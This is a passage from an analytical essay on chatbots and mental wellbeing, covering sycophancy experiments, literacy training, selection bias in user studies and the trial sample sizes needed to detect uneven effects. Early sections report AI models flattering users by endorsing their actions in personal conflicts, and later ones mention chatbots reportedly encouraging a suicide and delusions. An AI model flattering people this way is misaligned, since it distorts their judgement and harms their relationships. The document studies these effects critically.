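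People can also distrust a reply and still let it influence them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people whose actions were treated as justified rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

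In another experiment, 801 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply about it. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but flattery affected their judgement about as much either way. This is evidence against the third step of the argument, because people's distrust did not protect them. However, mild distrust of AI in general may protect people less than recognising that a particular reply is flattering them.

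The effects persisted when the researchers accounted for people's familiarity with AI, but they did report two moderators. Flattery more strongly affected people who saw the adviser as more objective, both in how right they felt and in how willing they were to make amends. In a separate experiment, flattery did more to convince people they were right if they had positive attitudes towards AI.

Both findings fit the idea that critical distance protects people, since someone who treats a chatbot as an objective judge has little critical distance from it. But participants gave these ratings after reading the reply, and they may have considered the adviser objective because it agreed with them.

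Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. They have good evidence for a broad effect but weaker evidence that knowledge makes no difference. They measured AI knowledge by how many AI models people had heard of, according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. A person could recognise ten names without knowing that chatbots flatter people.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from people who became less sure of themselves after the AI criticised them. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts that people brought from their own lives, so some of those who decided not to apologise may have been right.

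### Teaching people how chatbots work

Some researchers have taught AI skills to randomly chosen people instead of only measuring what people already know. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this with LLMimic, a game that takes about 15 minutes. Players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word of a sentence, imitate example answers, and choose between pairs of replies to earn the higher reward. In the trial, 141 people played the game and 133 watched a video about the history of AI.

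Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from people for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels, favouring those marked "Featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game, though the true reduction could be from 1% to 66% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99).

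Among people who had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no good cause. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, the game would reduce the figure to about 22%. But participants knew that no real money was changing hands. They also met the chatbot shortly after the game, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

The game didn't clearly help people tell good requests from bad ones. It reduced persuasion in all three scenarios, including the one about the charity. Among those who paid, players of the game gave more to the charity and less to the dubious chatbot than people who had watched the video, but these groups were small. General resistance to persuasion can itself be harmful. For example, training that increases it could make a suicidal man less likely to call a crisis line when a chatbot urges him to.

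The trial also does not establish why the game worked. The game raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy by about 4 points on a 10-item scale with a maximum of 70, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The ratings may not have captured what people learned. The game also included examples of manipulative messages and showed how AI can appeal to emotions, so it may simply have made people more wary.

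*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found something similar with a workshop for students. Its effects were clearer in how students used a language model for a science task than in their self-ratings, which predicted neither their behaviour during the task nor their results. Both studies suggest that training can change how people use AI, and that a questionnaire may miss the change. Neither tested whether training makes long-term use of a chatbot for emotional support safer.

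### Warnings about what can go wrong

Warnings are easier to provide than lessons, and many chatbots already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better. In the study, 116 Americans saw only the standard line, while another 384 also read a series of cards about specific risks, each with an example of a bad reply to a health question. All 500 then looked at the same five conversations about health.

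The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Explaining why chatbots make these mistakes had no clear additional effect. But people who had read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97). In their written comments, many said they would be more careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

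The researchers had asked everyone two test questions about AI before showing them anything. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. In contrast, Fernandes and colleagues found that people with more technical understanding were more overconfident, but they measured a different kind of confidence and used self-ratings of knowledge instead of a test.

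The warning cards lowered trust more among people who knew less. The reported coefficients imply a drop of roughly 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong, and of only 0.1 among people who got both right. Confidence about when to rely on a chatbot rose only among the more knowledgeable, so the less knowledgeable became warier without feeling better able to decide when to use one.

This is a proper test of moderation, but it tests the effect of a warning rather than of a chatbot. The analysis was also exploratory, and with so many possible interactions to test, the result for trust (p = 0.033) could easily be chance. The result for confidence (p = 0.001) is harder to dismiss. But people can be confident in a wrong decision, and Zhou, Tu and colleagues did not measure whether anybody made better decisions.

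Warnings may do least for people who use chatbots for company. Emotional companionship was the only one of five uses for which participants preferred a chatbot to a search engine whether or not they had read the cards, and the cards did not significantly change that preference. Few lonely people would turn to a search engine for company, so a comparison with calling a friend would have been more informative. Still, a warning about false medical facts gives a lonely person little reason to stop talking to a chatbot they value as a listener.

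### When the least skilled gain the most

Research on work suggests that, contrary to the hypothesis about skill, less skilled users can benefit more from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies to customers. With its help, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did better work, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

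*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite pattern from a randomised trial of 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average the adviser made no difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

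AI may help less skilled people when it supplies the skill they lack and hurt them when they have to judge what it tells them, which could explain both results. Suppose a novice makes the right decision 40% of the time alone and an expert 80%. One AI makes a single suggestion, which is right 70% of the time. Another makes five suggestions, exactly one of which is right. The novice can't tell which one is right and picks at random, while the expert picks the right one 90% of the time.

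| | Alone | Follows the single suggestion | Chooses among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Expert | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The novice gains 30 points with the first AI and loses 20 with the second, while the expert does worse with the first and slightly better with the second. The support agents' AI resembled the first because it suggested replies to familiar kinds of problem, and agents could often use those replies unchanged. The Kenyan business owners were closer to the second case because they had to decide which advice suited their business. So were the people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, who had to choose among the conditions a chatbot mentioned.

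A trial in a Turkish high school doesn't fit the rule so well. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) studied nearly 1,000 students practising mathematics. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to teach, and the rest with only their textbooks and notes. The teaching version used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton).

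Fernandes and colleagues cite a trial in which an ordinary chatbot raised students' performance during practice by 48%. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the trial, reports that after the researchers took the chatbot away, the students who had used it did 17% worse than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues think that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

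In this case the AI did supply the missing skill, and that seems to have caused the harm. Students could get answers without learning how to work them out, so the harm appeared only when they had to work without the AI. The rule needs an exception for skills that people will later need without AI. The trial also shows that skill can be an outcome of AI use as well as a moderator of its effects, which is another reason to measure it before people start using a chatbot.

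Even with that exception, the rule is only an explanation after the fact. The three studies differed in almost everything, including the country, the task and the software. They also measured skill at a job or a school subject, not AI literacy or experience of therapy.

The rule predicts that, in emotional support, the same chatbot could help and harm the same person on the same evening. A shy man who wants to make up with his sister may benefit more than most people from help with wording an apology. But if he asks whether he owes her one, he has to judge the answer himself, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the answer may well flatter him. If he has the chatbot write all his difficult messages, he may also get no better at writing them, like the students who practised with GPT-4. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to ask a chatbot for either help with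 wording or a verdict, and comparing the effects across skill levels.

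## Why testimonials and volunteers give a skewed picture

Most evidence about how chatbots affect wellbeing comes from people who chose to use one, kept using it and then agreed to answer questions about it. Each stage leaves some people out, and those who remain tend to be more skilled, or to have benefited more, than those left out.

### From all users to the few who speak

People have to try a chatbot before they can report on it. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* describes a study in which the heaviest AI users were more likely to be young, male, well educated, well off and urban. They probably have above-average AI literacy. But Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more interested in using it.

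Many people who try a chatbot soon stop using it. Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, grouped users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, by how they used it. More than half (52.2%) were "early dropouts", and only 5.7% were "power users" or "intensive users". Someone who asks vague questions and gets generic answers has little reason to come back, so those who stay are probably more skilled and more likely to have benefited. There are exceptions, since some people leave because they feel better and some stay because they have become dependent.

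Researchers often exclude from studies people who are suicidal or psychotic, for good ethical reasons, and so lose some of the most vulnerable users. Some studies accept only people who have used a chatbot for a month or more, which removes most of those who tried it and disliked it. Eligible people are more likely to join if they have free time and don't mind consent forms, or if they already like the chatbot.

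Not everyone who joins a study finishes it. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to complete the final survey. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a chatbot could help people understand medical research. Of 128 eligible people, 83 completed the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the last. All 50 had correctly answered a question about health statistics. The researchers think this group was probably more health-literate than the American public, even though they had excluded anyone with medical training.

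Each of these filters can be weak and together they can still skew the sample. If skilled users are only 1.2 times as likely as others to pass each of five filters, they are 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as likely to pass all five. A population that is 70% skilled would then produce a sample that is about 85% skilled.

People who give testimonials have also decided to speak in public. Suppose a chatbot has 7,000 skilled users and 3,000 less skilled users. It helps 60% of the skilled users and harms 10%. It helps 30% of the less skilled users and harms another 30%. The rest are unaffected. Online posts about the chatbot come from 5% of the skilled users it helps, 2% of the less skilled users it helps, and 1% of all the users it harms.

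| | Users | Helped | Harmed | Posts by people it helped | Posts by people it harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 7,000 | 4,200 | 700 | 210 | 7 |
| Less skilled | 3,000 | 900 | 900 | 18 | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,100 | 1,600 | 228 | 16 |

Of the 244 posts, 93% are positive, although the chatbot helped only 51% of its users. Less skilled users make up more than half of the people it harmed, but those 900 people wrote only nine posts. Two-thirds of the posts by less skilled users are positive, even though the chatbot harmed as many of these users as it helped.

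The posting rates are invented, but harmed users have good reasons to post less. They may be ashamed or ill, or they may not know that the chatbot contributed to the harm. A man who stops calling his sister because a chatbot took his side may never think of this as harm.

The relationship between posts and users is

positive posts / negative posts = (people helped / people harmed) × (posting rate of the helped / posting rate of the harmed).

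In this example, 14.25 = 3.19 × 4.47. Someone who reads the posts can calculate 14.25 but not the other two numbers. A chatbot that harmed as many people as it helped would get the same mix of posts if the people it helped were 14.25 times as likely to post as the people it harmed. Reading more posts would not help, because the posting rates would still be unknown.

### Ash users who answered surveys

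Even a study with more than a thousand participants can have the same problem if it has no control group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash for four weeks. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes Ash. On average, users' sleep, relationships and life satisfaction improved slightly, with life satisfaction rising from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10.

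The analysis included only people who answered the in-app questionnaire at both the start and week 4. The researchers compared them with a random sample of 1,000 other users. The typical participant had used Ash on 19 of the first 28 days, compared with 11 for the typical person in the random sample, and had sent about twice as many messages. The difference from ordinary users was probably larger than this, because the random sample included only people still using Ash in their fourth week.

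A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1,000 people start using an app that does nothing. Over the next month, life satisfaction happens to rise by 2 points for half of them and fall by 2 points for the other half. If 40% of the people who feel better answer the final survey, but only 20% of those who feel worse, the researchers will hear from 200 of the first group and 100 of the second. They will report an average gain of

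(200 × 2 − 100 × 2) / 300 = 0.67 points,

which is more than the gain among Ash users. Nobody has shown that Ash users who felt worse were less likely to answer. The bias could even run the other way, since Van Swearingen and colleagues point out that people may leave because they feel well and no longer need support. They also acknowledge that some improvement may have been natural recovery, because people often look for help when they feel unusually bad.

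The study also checked for harm by asking people how strongly they agreed that they had special abilities that others lack. The average answer hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring about grandiose delusions. But a few people could have become much more grandiose without noticeably changing the average across 1,284 answers, and anyone who became too ill to fill in the questionnaire was left out.

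Users who returned to the app on more days improved slightly more, and the researchers suggest encouraging people to come back regularly. But people may come back because they are improving. The same explanation could apply to Wolfe and colleagues' results. They used a model to predict depression scores for 23,813 Ash users and found that power users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and early dropouts by only 0.13. Only 298 people, or 0.3% of the 102,684 in the study, had filled in the depression questionnaire both at the start and at three weeks.

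A comparison group does not solve the problem if its members also choose whether to take part. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, emailed a survey invitation to 5,879 people who had used Ash at least six times in six months and 15,270 who had registered but used it at most once. Of the active users, 4.5% completed the survey. Only 0.7% of the others did, although the researchers offered them an extra $10 in reminder emails.

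Among respondents with a chronic illness, 61.4% of the 169 active users thought their mental health had improved over the six months, compared with 34.3% of the 73 others. Active users were also better at taking their medication and missed work less often. The two groups were similar in age, gender and insurance, and the researchers adjusted for high blood pressure, the only illness whose frequency differed significantly between them. They did not adjust for motivation, which might lead a person both to keep using an app and to remember their pills.

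The definitions of the groups could also hide harm. Someone who felt worse and quit after three conversations would belong to neither group, while someone who did so after one would count as a non-user, which would make Ash look better by comparison.

The opinions of people who have been in therapy are particularly relevant to the hypothesis about skill, because they can compare a chatbot with a therapist. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67.1% of 258 Ash users who had spoken to a mental health professional rated the AI as more helpful. Some of them may well have started using Ash because therapy had disappointed them, while people who were happy with their therapist had less reason to download it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what therapy patients in general would think.

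### Feedback from Wysa and Replika users

*AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* (Welstead, 2025), a University of Sussex news release, describes an analysis of feedback from 4,000 users of the mental health app Wysa. According to the release, therapy was "more successful" when users developed emotional intimacy with the AI. Eight days later the university published a second version, *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close*, which kept "work best" in the headline but made the more cautious claim that people experience positive changes in wellbeing when they develop this intimacy.

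Researchers can't show that a chatbot works best for people who feel close to it without knowing how everyone else fared. People who felt nothing and deleted the app probably left little feedback. Closeness might also be a result of getting better, since people often feel warmly towards whatever they think has helped them. If people who grew attached and then became dependent rarely leave feedback, closeness will look safer than it is. There is some reason to worry about this, because in Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT, people with a stronger tendency to become attached were lonelier at the end.

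One of the Sussex researchers, Runyu Shi, said that "extraordinary numbers of people say this works for them". This is probably true, but an app with millions of users can easily have thousands of satisfied ones while failing most of the rest. Shi also warned that chatbots may leave dangerous beliefs unchallenged.

Public reviews go through even more filters. *User perceptions and experiences of an AI-driven conversational agent* analyses 159 reviews of Wysa posted on Google Play over about four years. Companies then choose which stories to repeat. Wysa used its blog to promote an article in The Metro by a man who had used the app during a difficult time. His opinion was independent, since the company had no direct contact with him while he was testing the app, but Wysa chose to publicise it.

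Perhaps the most striking testimonials come from a survey of students who used the companion chatbot Replika. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues emailed randomly chosen users in late 2021 and paid each participant $20. Thirty of the 1,006 participants wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, and one of them called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

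The researchers invited people at random, but those who answered were not a random sample of Replika users. Participants had to be adult students who had used the app for more than a month and were willing to spend 40 to 60 minutes on a survey. The survey could not include anyone who had died by suicide, whether or not Replika had contributed. But it may also have missed some people whom Replika helped, because it did not ask about suicide directly.

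Maples and colleagues sorted people's experiences into four positive outcomes: company, something like therapy, positive changes in life, and not attempting suicide. Of the participants, 63.3% had at least one. The researchers reported complaints separately, including one from a person who felt dependent on Replika, and saw no clear pattern of harm. They warn that the results need further study because of selection bias.

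Later writers can easily leave out that warning. In a passage on "population-level reach", the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites the survey as showing that 3% of "Replika users" reported halted suicidal thoughts. Replika had almost 25 million users, so 3% would be nearly 750,000 people, far more than the survey can support.

The 30 students also complicate the idea that critical distance protects people. They were about as likely as other participants to recognise that Replika was software, but more likely to find it humanlike (p = 0.006). Their gratitude may have made it seem more human, or people in despair may get more comfort from a chatbot if they don't keep it at a distance. A survey of satisfied users can't show how many people with the same attitude came to harm.

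### Why randomising volunteers doesn't make them representative

Random assignment makes the people who get the chatbot comparable with those who don't, but everyone in the trial is still a volunteer.

If people who expect to gain more from a chatbot are more likely to take part in a study, and their expectations are at least partly right, the average effect will be larger among volunteers than among everyone else. Economists call this selection on gains. It differs from more familiar problems, such as volunteers being better educated, because researchers can measure education and give more weight to the less educated people in their sample, but they usually can't measure how much each person stands to gain.

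Suppose that 1,000 people are identical in age, education, illness and AI literacy. A chatbot would raise wellbeing by 4 points in half of them and lower it by 2 in the other half, so the average effect is +1. They have all tried a chatbot before and have some idea of whether it suits them. As a result, 30% of those who would gain volunteer for a trial, but only 10% of those who would lose. The trial will have 150 of the first and 50 of the second, and the average effect on them is

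(150 × 4 − 50 × 2) / 200 = +2.5.

If the researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the chatbot, they will get an unbiased estimate of +2.5 for the 200 volunteers, but this is two and a half times the average effect for the 1,000 people. Reweighting the sample by age, education or skill would not change the estimate, because everyone has the same age, education and skill.

Some evidence suggests that people know what suits them. In the experiment by Shi, Fang and colleagues, the AI's advantage over a human stranger was mostly confined to people who had chosen the AI. But participants were rating a five-minute chat, and Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika suggested that people can think a chatbot has helped them without any clear sign that it has. If the keenest volunteers are people with little AI literacy and unrealistic hopes, a trial could even underestimate the average benefit.

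When people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, the effect on those who choose it is the one that matters, so a trial is useful if its volunteers resemble them. Such a trial is less informative when somebody else makes the choice. According to Welstead, NHS trusts in Britain use Wysa to support patients on waiting lists. Those patients asked for therapy, so a trial of people who responded to an advertisement for a chatbot may not show how it will affect them.

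### Exclusions and dropout

Trials differ greatly in how many participants they lose and how many of those losses they can report. The table compares three randomised trials from earlier sections with *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of Ash.

| Study | Chatbot | Comparison group | First count | Last count | Share remaining |
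|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and colleagues | Ash | None | 1,808 user records | 299 analysed | 17% |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind or ChatGPT | No chatbot | 185 recruits | 147 analysed | 79% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 183 randomised | 155 finished | 85% |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish | Waiting list | 486 students | About 350 answered the final survey | 72% |

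The Ash pilot's count looks much worse than the other three mainly because it starts earlier. The others start with people who had already volunteered and qualified. Of the pilot's 1,808 records, the researchers removed 563 as potentially fraudulent, which was appropriate. Another 344 people declined to take part, 56 had technical problems, and 546 did not meet the inclusion criteria.

Those criteria excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, so the pilot can't show how Ash affects them. Participants also had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so a person who filled in the first questionnaire, had one upsetting conversation and never came back would count as ineligible rather than as a dropout. Even so, the researchers classed 57.2% of the remaining participants as non-responders.

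Losing people after a study has started is more damaging than excluding them beforehand. A trial that excludes suicidal people can still produce correct results for everyone else. But if people harmed by the chatbot stop answering questionnaires while the control group carries on, the results may be wrong even for the people who joined.

Researchers can work out how much missing people could change a result by assuming the best and the worst about them. In the Ash pilot, depression got worse in 5 of the 217 people with scores at six weeks, or 2.3%. The other 82 had no score, so the true rate was somewhere between 1.7% (5/299), if none of them got worse, and 29% (87/299), if all of them did. A rate of 29% is very unlikely, and when Hull and colleagues tested whether missing scores affected their main results, they found no significant difference. But the true rate could easily be several times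 2.3%. If a fifth of the missing people got worse, for example, it would be about 7%.

Use of Ash in the pilot also fell steadily, from 99% of participants in the first two weeks to 54% in weeks 7 to 10 and 35% in the second half of the year. Most participants had stopped using the chatbot some time before the 12-month results, so those results can't easily show what a year of use does.

### Correcting for people who keep their chats private

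Statistical methods can sometimes correct for people missing from a sample. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how using Character.AI for companionship relates to wellbeing. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 had used the platform for over a month and talked to at least three characters, and 1,131 of these completed the survey. The researchers offered those who completed it another $20 for their chat histories, but only 237 (21%) agreed.

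To donate their chats, people had to install a browser extension and download and upload files, which the researchers think favoured digitally literate users. Compared with people who kept their chats private, donors had used Character.AI for longer, told chatbots more about themselves, were more likely to be single and had lower wellbeing. The paper's text also describes donors as more intensive users, but the regression it cites shows the opposite.

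Zhang and colleagues used a method developed by the economist James Heckman. It starts with an equation for who donates. A person donates if

a·z + u > 0,

where z stands for traits the researchers measured, such as age, a for the weight of each trait, and u for everything they didn't measure, such as patience with software. A second equation describes wellbeing as b·x + e, where x is another set of measured traits and e is again everything else.

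If u and e are unrelated, the missing people don't bias the second equation. But suppose that patient people are both more likely to donate and happier. Then the average wellbeing of donors with given traits will be

b·x + c × λ(a·z), with λ(k) = φ(k)/Φ(k),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at k and Φ is the area to its left. For someone with an 80% chance of donating, λ is 0.35. For someone with a 21% chance, it is 1.37. A person who was unlikely to donate but did so anyway must have had a strong unmeasured reason, so the correction is larger. The method estimates c by checking whether such people are happier or unhappier than their measured traits predict.

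The method requires u and e to follow a joint bell curve, which nobody can check directly. It also works much better if something affects donation but not wellbeing. The researchers could have created such a factor by randomly offering some people $10 and others $30. Instead, their equation for donation used only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used Character.AI, all of which were also in the equation for wellbeing.

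The correction therefore depended entirely on the assumed curve. Since λ is close to a straight line over much of its range, the effect of selection is hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of age or relationship status. Consistent with this, the 95% interval for the association between being single and wellbeing was nearly five times as wide in the corrected analysis (−0.97 to 0.48) as in the full survey (−0.62 to −0.31). The smaller number of people would by itself only about double the width.

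A simpler and more convincing check was to compare the donors' results with those of all 1,131 people surveyed, since the survey had recorded everyone's wellbeing. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing in both groups, but other results differed. For example, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing in the full survey (β = 0.27) but not in the analysis of donated chats (β = −0.08). Neither the correction nor the comparison could account for people who had tried Character.AI for a week and left, because they were never eligible for the survey.

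### Case reports and lawsuits

Newspapers, doctors and courts give the opposite impression because they hear mostly about severe harm. The New Statesman (2023) mentioned a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after a chatbot on an app called Chai encouraged him to. Someone who used the same app for a week and lost interest would not have been in the news. A psychiatrist will write up a patient whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, but not one who used it to plan meals. Lawsuits are expensive, so they usually make sense only if the harm is serious and there are records to prove it.

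Online forums about chatbot addiction have a similar bias. *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of forum posts that found three types of addiction. Such posts may be a good way to learn what chatbot addiction is like, but people write them because they think they have a problem, so the posts can't show how common addiction is.

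Counting published cases doesn't reveal the risk either. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and doctors have published 100 cases of serious harm. The chatbot could be seriously harming one user in 100,000, with doctors publishing every case, or one user in 100, with doctors publishing one case in a thousand. The number of published cases is the same, but the risk is a thousand times higher in the second case.

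Case reports could also over-represent experienced users of AI, even if those users are at lower risk. An isolated person who doesn't know what a language model is may be less likely to reach a specialist, save the conversations or connect them with the illness. The woman who believed she could reach her dead brother and the man who had taken magic mushrooms were both experienced users, but that doesn't show that experience offers no protection.

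### What a testimonial can establish

A single reliable account of help or harm can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that chatbots never help anyone or that a chatbot is safe for everybody.

Even one such case is hard to establish, because the person can't know how they would have fared without the chatbot. Some of the 30 Replika users might have called a friend instead, or the crisis might have passed. The users may still be right, and their accounts are a good reason to run a careful trial and to be cautious about suddenly taking such a chatbot away from people who rely on it, but they don't show that Replika prevents more suicides than it contributes to.

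Chat logs are stronger evidence of what a chatbot did. For instance, ChatGPT's encouragement of the man who had taken mushrooms was a fault in the chatbot, whether or not it made him more ill. Logs can also show whether a user left out an important fact, asked for a second opinion or ignored a warning, details that people may not remember or mention in a review.

Testimonials also help researchers decide what to measure. If several people write that a chatbot helped because they had already learned in therapy to recognise a spiral of worry, researchers can ask participants about that skill before a trial begins. They then need to test whether the skill makes a difference among people who have not written testimonials, including those who gave up on the chatbot after a day.

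## Estimating uneven effects from trial data

Suppose that researchers have recruited a varied group of people, tested everyone's skill, and then tossed a coin for each person to decide who gets a chatbot. They can estimate how the chatbot's effect depends on skill by fitting one equation to the results:

Y = a + bT + cS + dTS + error.

Y is a person's wellbeing at the end of the trial. T is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for people without it. S is 1 for skilled people and 0 for everyone else. The error covers everything else that affects a person's wellbeing, from a new job to a bad night's sleep. The product TS is 1 only for skilled people with the chatbot, so the average scores are:

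| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | a | a + b | b |
| Skilled | a + c | a + b + c + d | b + d |

The invented scores for people with and without experience of therapy fit this pattern. If experience moderates the effect, people who have been in therapy score 60 without the chatbot and 63 with it, while the others score 50 and 45. Then a = 50, b = −5, c = 10 and d = 8. Here c is the advantage experienced people have without a chatbot, and d is the interaction, the amount by which the chatbot's effect on them exceeds its effect on the others. If experience only predicts wellbeing, a = 42, b = 3, c = 18 and d = 0.

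The coefficient b is the effect when S = 0, and it is easily mistaken for the average effect. In the first case b is −5, but if 80% of participants are experienced, the average effect is −5 + 0.80 × 8 = +1.4. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) discusses how to interpret such terms, and one of its readers describes a study of hospitals in which researchers made this mistake. The coefficient for leadership on safety was roughly +1 and its interaction with hospital size roughly −1, so strong leadership went with more learning from safety incidents in small hospitals, but there was no association in large ones. The researchers still concluded that leadership mattered in general and mattered more in small hospitals. Subtracting the average of S from everybody's S before fitting the equation avoids the mistake, because b then becomes the average effect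 for the sample.

The effects in the last column of the table are conditional average treatment effects. In general,

τ(x) = the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with X = x,

where X can be one trait or several, such as skill, age and severity of depression together. A trial that reports τ for skilled and unskilled people separately is more useful than one that reports a single average, because readers can work out the average for a population with a different mix of the two. This works only if the volunteers in each group respond like the people in that group who didn't volunteer. And τ(x) is still an average. If it is +3 for skilled people, every one of them may have gained 3 points, or some may have gained 20 while others lost 10.

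Researchers can add other traits to the equation. In an earlier example, a chatbot raised wellbeing by 3 points in most people but lowered it by 5 in vulnerable people, and skill made no difference. Because unskilled people were more often vulnerable, the equation above would give d = 3.2. If the researchers also record vulnerability, V, and add the terms eV and fTV, they will correctly find d = 0 and f = −8. Adding only eV, as researchers often do when they "control for" a trait, would leave d at 3.2, because eV allows for vulnerable people being less happy in general but not for the chatbot affecting them differently.

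### How many people a trial needs

Estimates from a trial vary by chance, and the standard error measures by how much. Suppose that N people take part, half of them get the chatbot, and wellbeing has a standard deviation of σ within each group. The average effect is the difference between two means, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

If half the participants are skilled, the interaction compares four means, each based on N/4 people. Its standard error is

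√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes 4 times as many people. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, that multiplies the number by 4 again, to 16.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. If σ is 15 points, detecting an average effect of 3 points takes 784 people, and detecting an interaction of 1.5 points takes 12,544.

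The factor of 16 depends on how uneven the effects are. Gelman had in mind treatments that work fairly similarly for everyone, like the one in the first row of the table below. The next two rows are also his examples, and the last is the invented chatbot that helps skilled users and harms the rest. Every row assumes two groups of equal size.

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction, relative to the average effect |
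|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 3 | −5 | −1 | 8 | one-sixteenth |

When a chatbot helps one group and harms the other, the two effects partly cancel out in the average, but the difference between them (the interaction) is larger than either effect alone. With σ at 15, detecting the average effect of −1 would take about 7,000 people, but detecting the difference of 8 would take only about 440. A trial that finds no average effect may therefore still be large enough to detect a serious reversal, if the researchers measured the right trait.

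Things get harder when one group is small. If a proportion p of the sample is unskilled, the number of people needed to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect rises by a factor of

1/(p(1 − p)).

The sample needed to detect an interaction, meaning a difference in effect between skilled and unskilled people, is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the unskilled share of the sample. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and 11.1 when p is 10%. At 10%, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about 11 times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes about 44 times. Detecting an 8-point difference would take about 1,200 people, instead of the 440 needed with equal groups, unless the researchers deliberately recruited more unskilled people.

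Poor measurement can increase the required sample even more. If researchers used self-ratings that correlate at only 0.24 with real skill, the difference of 8 points would shrink to little more than 1, as an earlier calculation showed. Detecting that would take more than 18,000 people, even with equal groups. A researcher with a limited budget may do better to give 1,000 people a good skill test than to ask 10,000 people to rate themselves.

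Trials that are too small also exaggerate the interactions they detect. In his first post on the subject (2018), Gelman calculated that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Significant estimates of that interaction are, on average, more than three times too large. In the trial with 784 people, the interaction has a standard error of 2.1 points, so only estimates above about 4.2 points count as significant. If the true interaction is 1.5 points, an accurate estimate will not be significant, and the significant estimates will average about 5 points.

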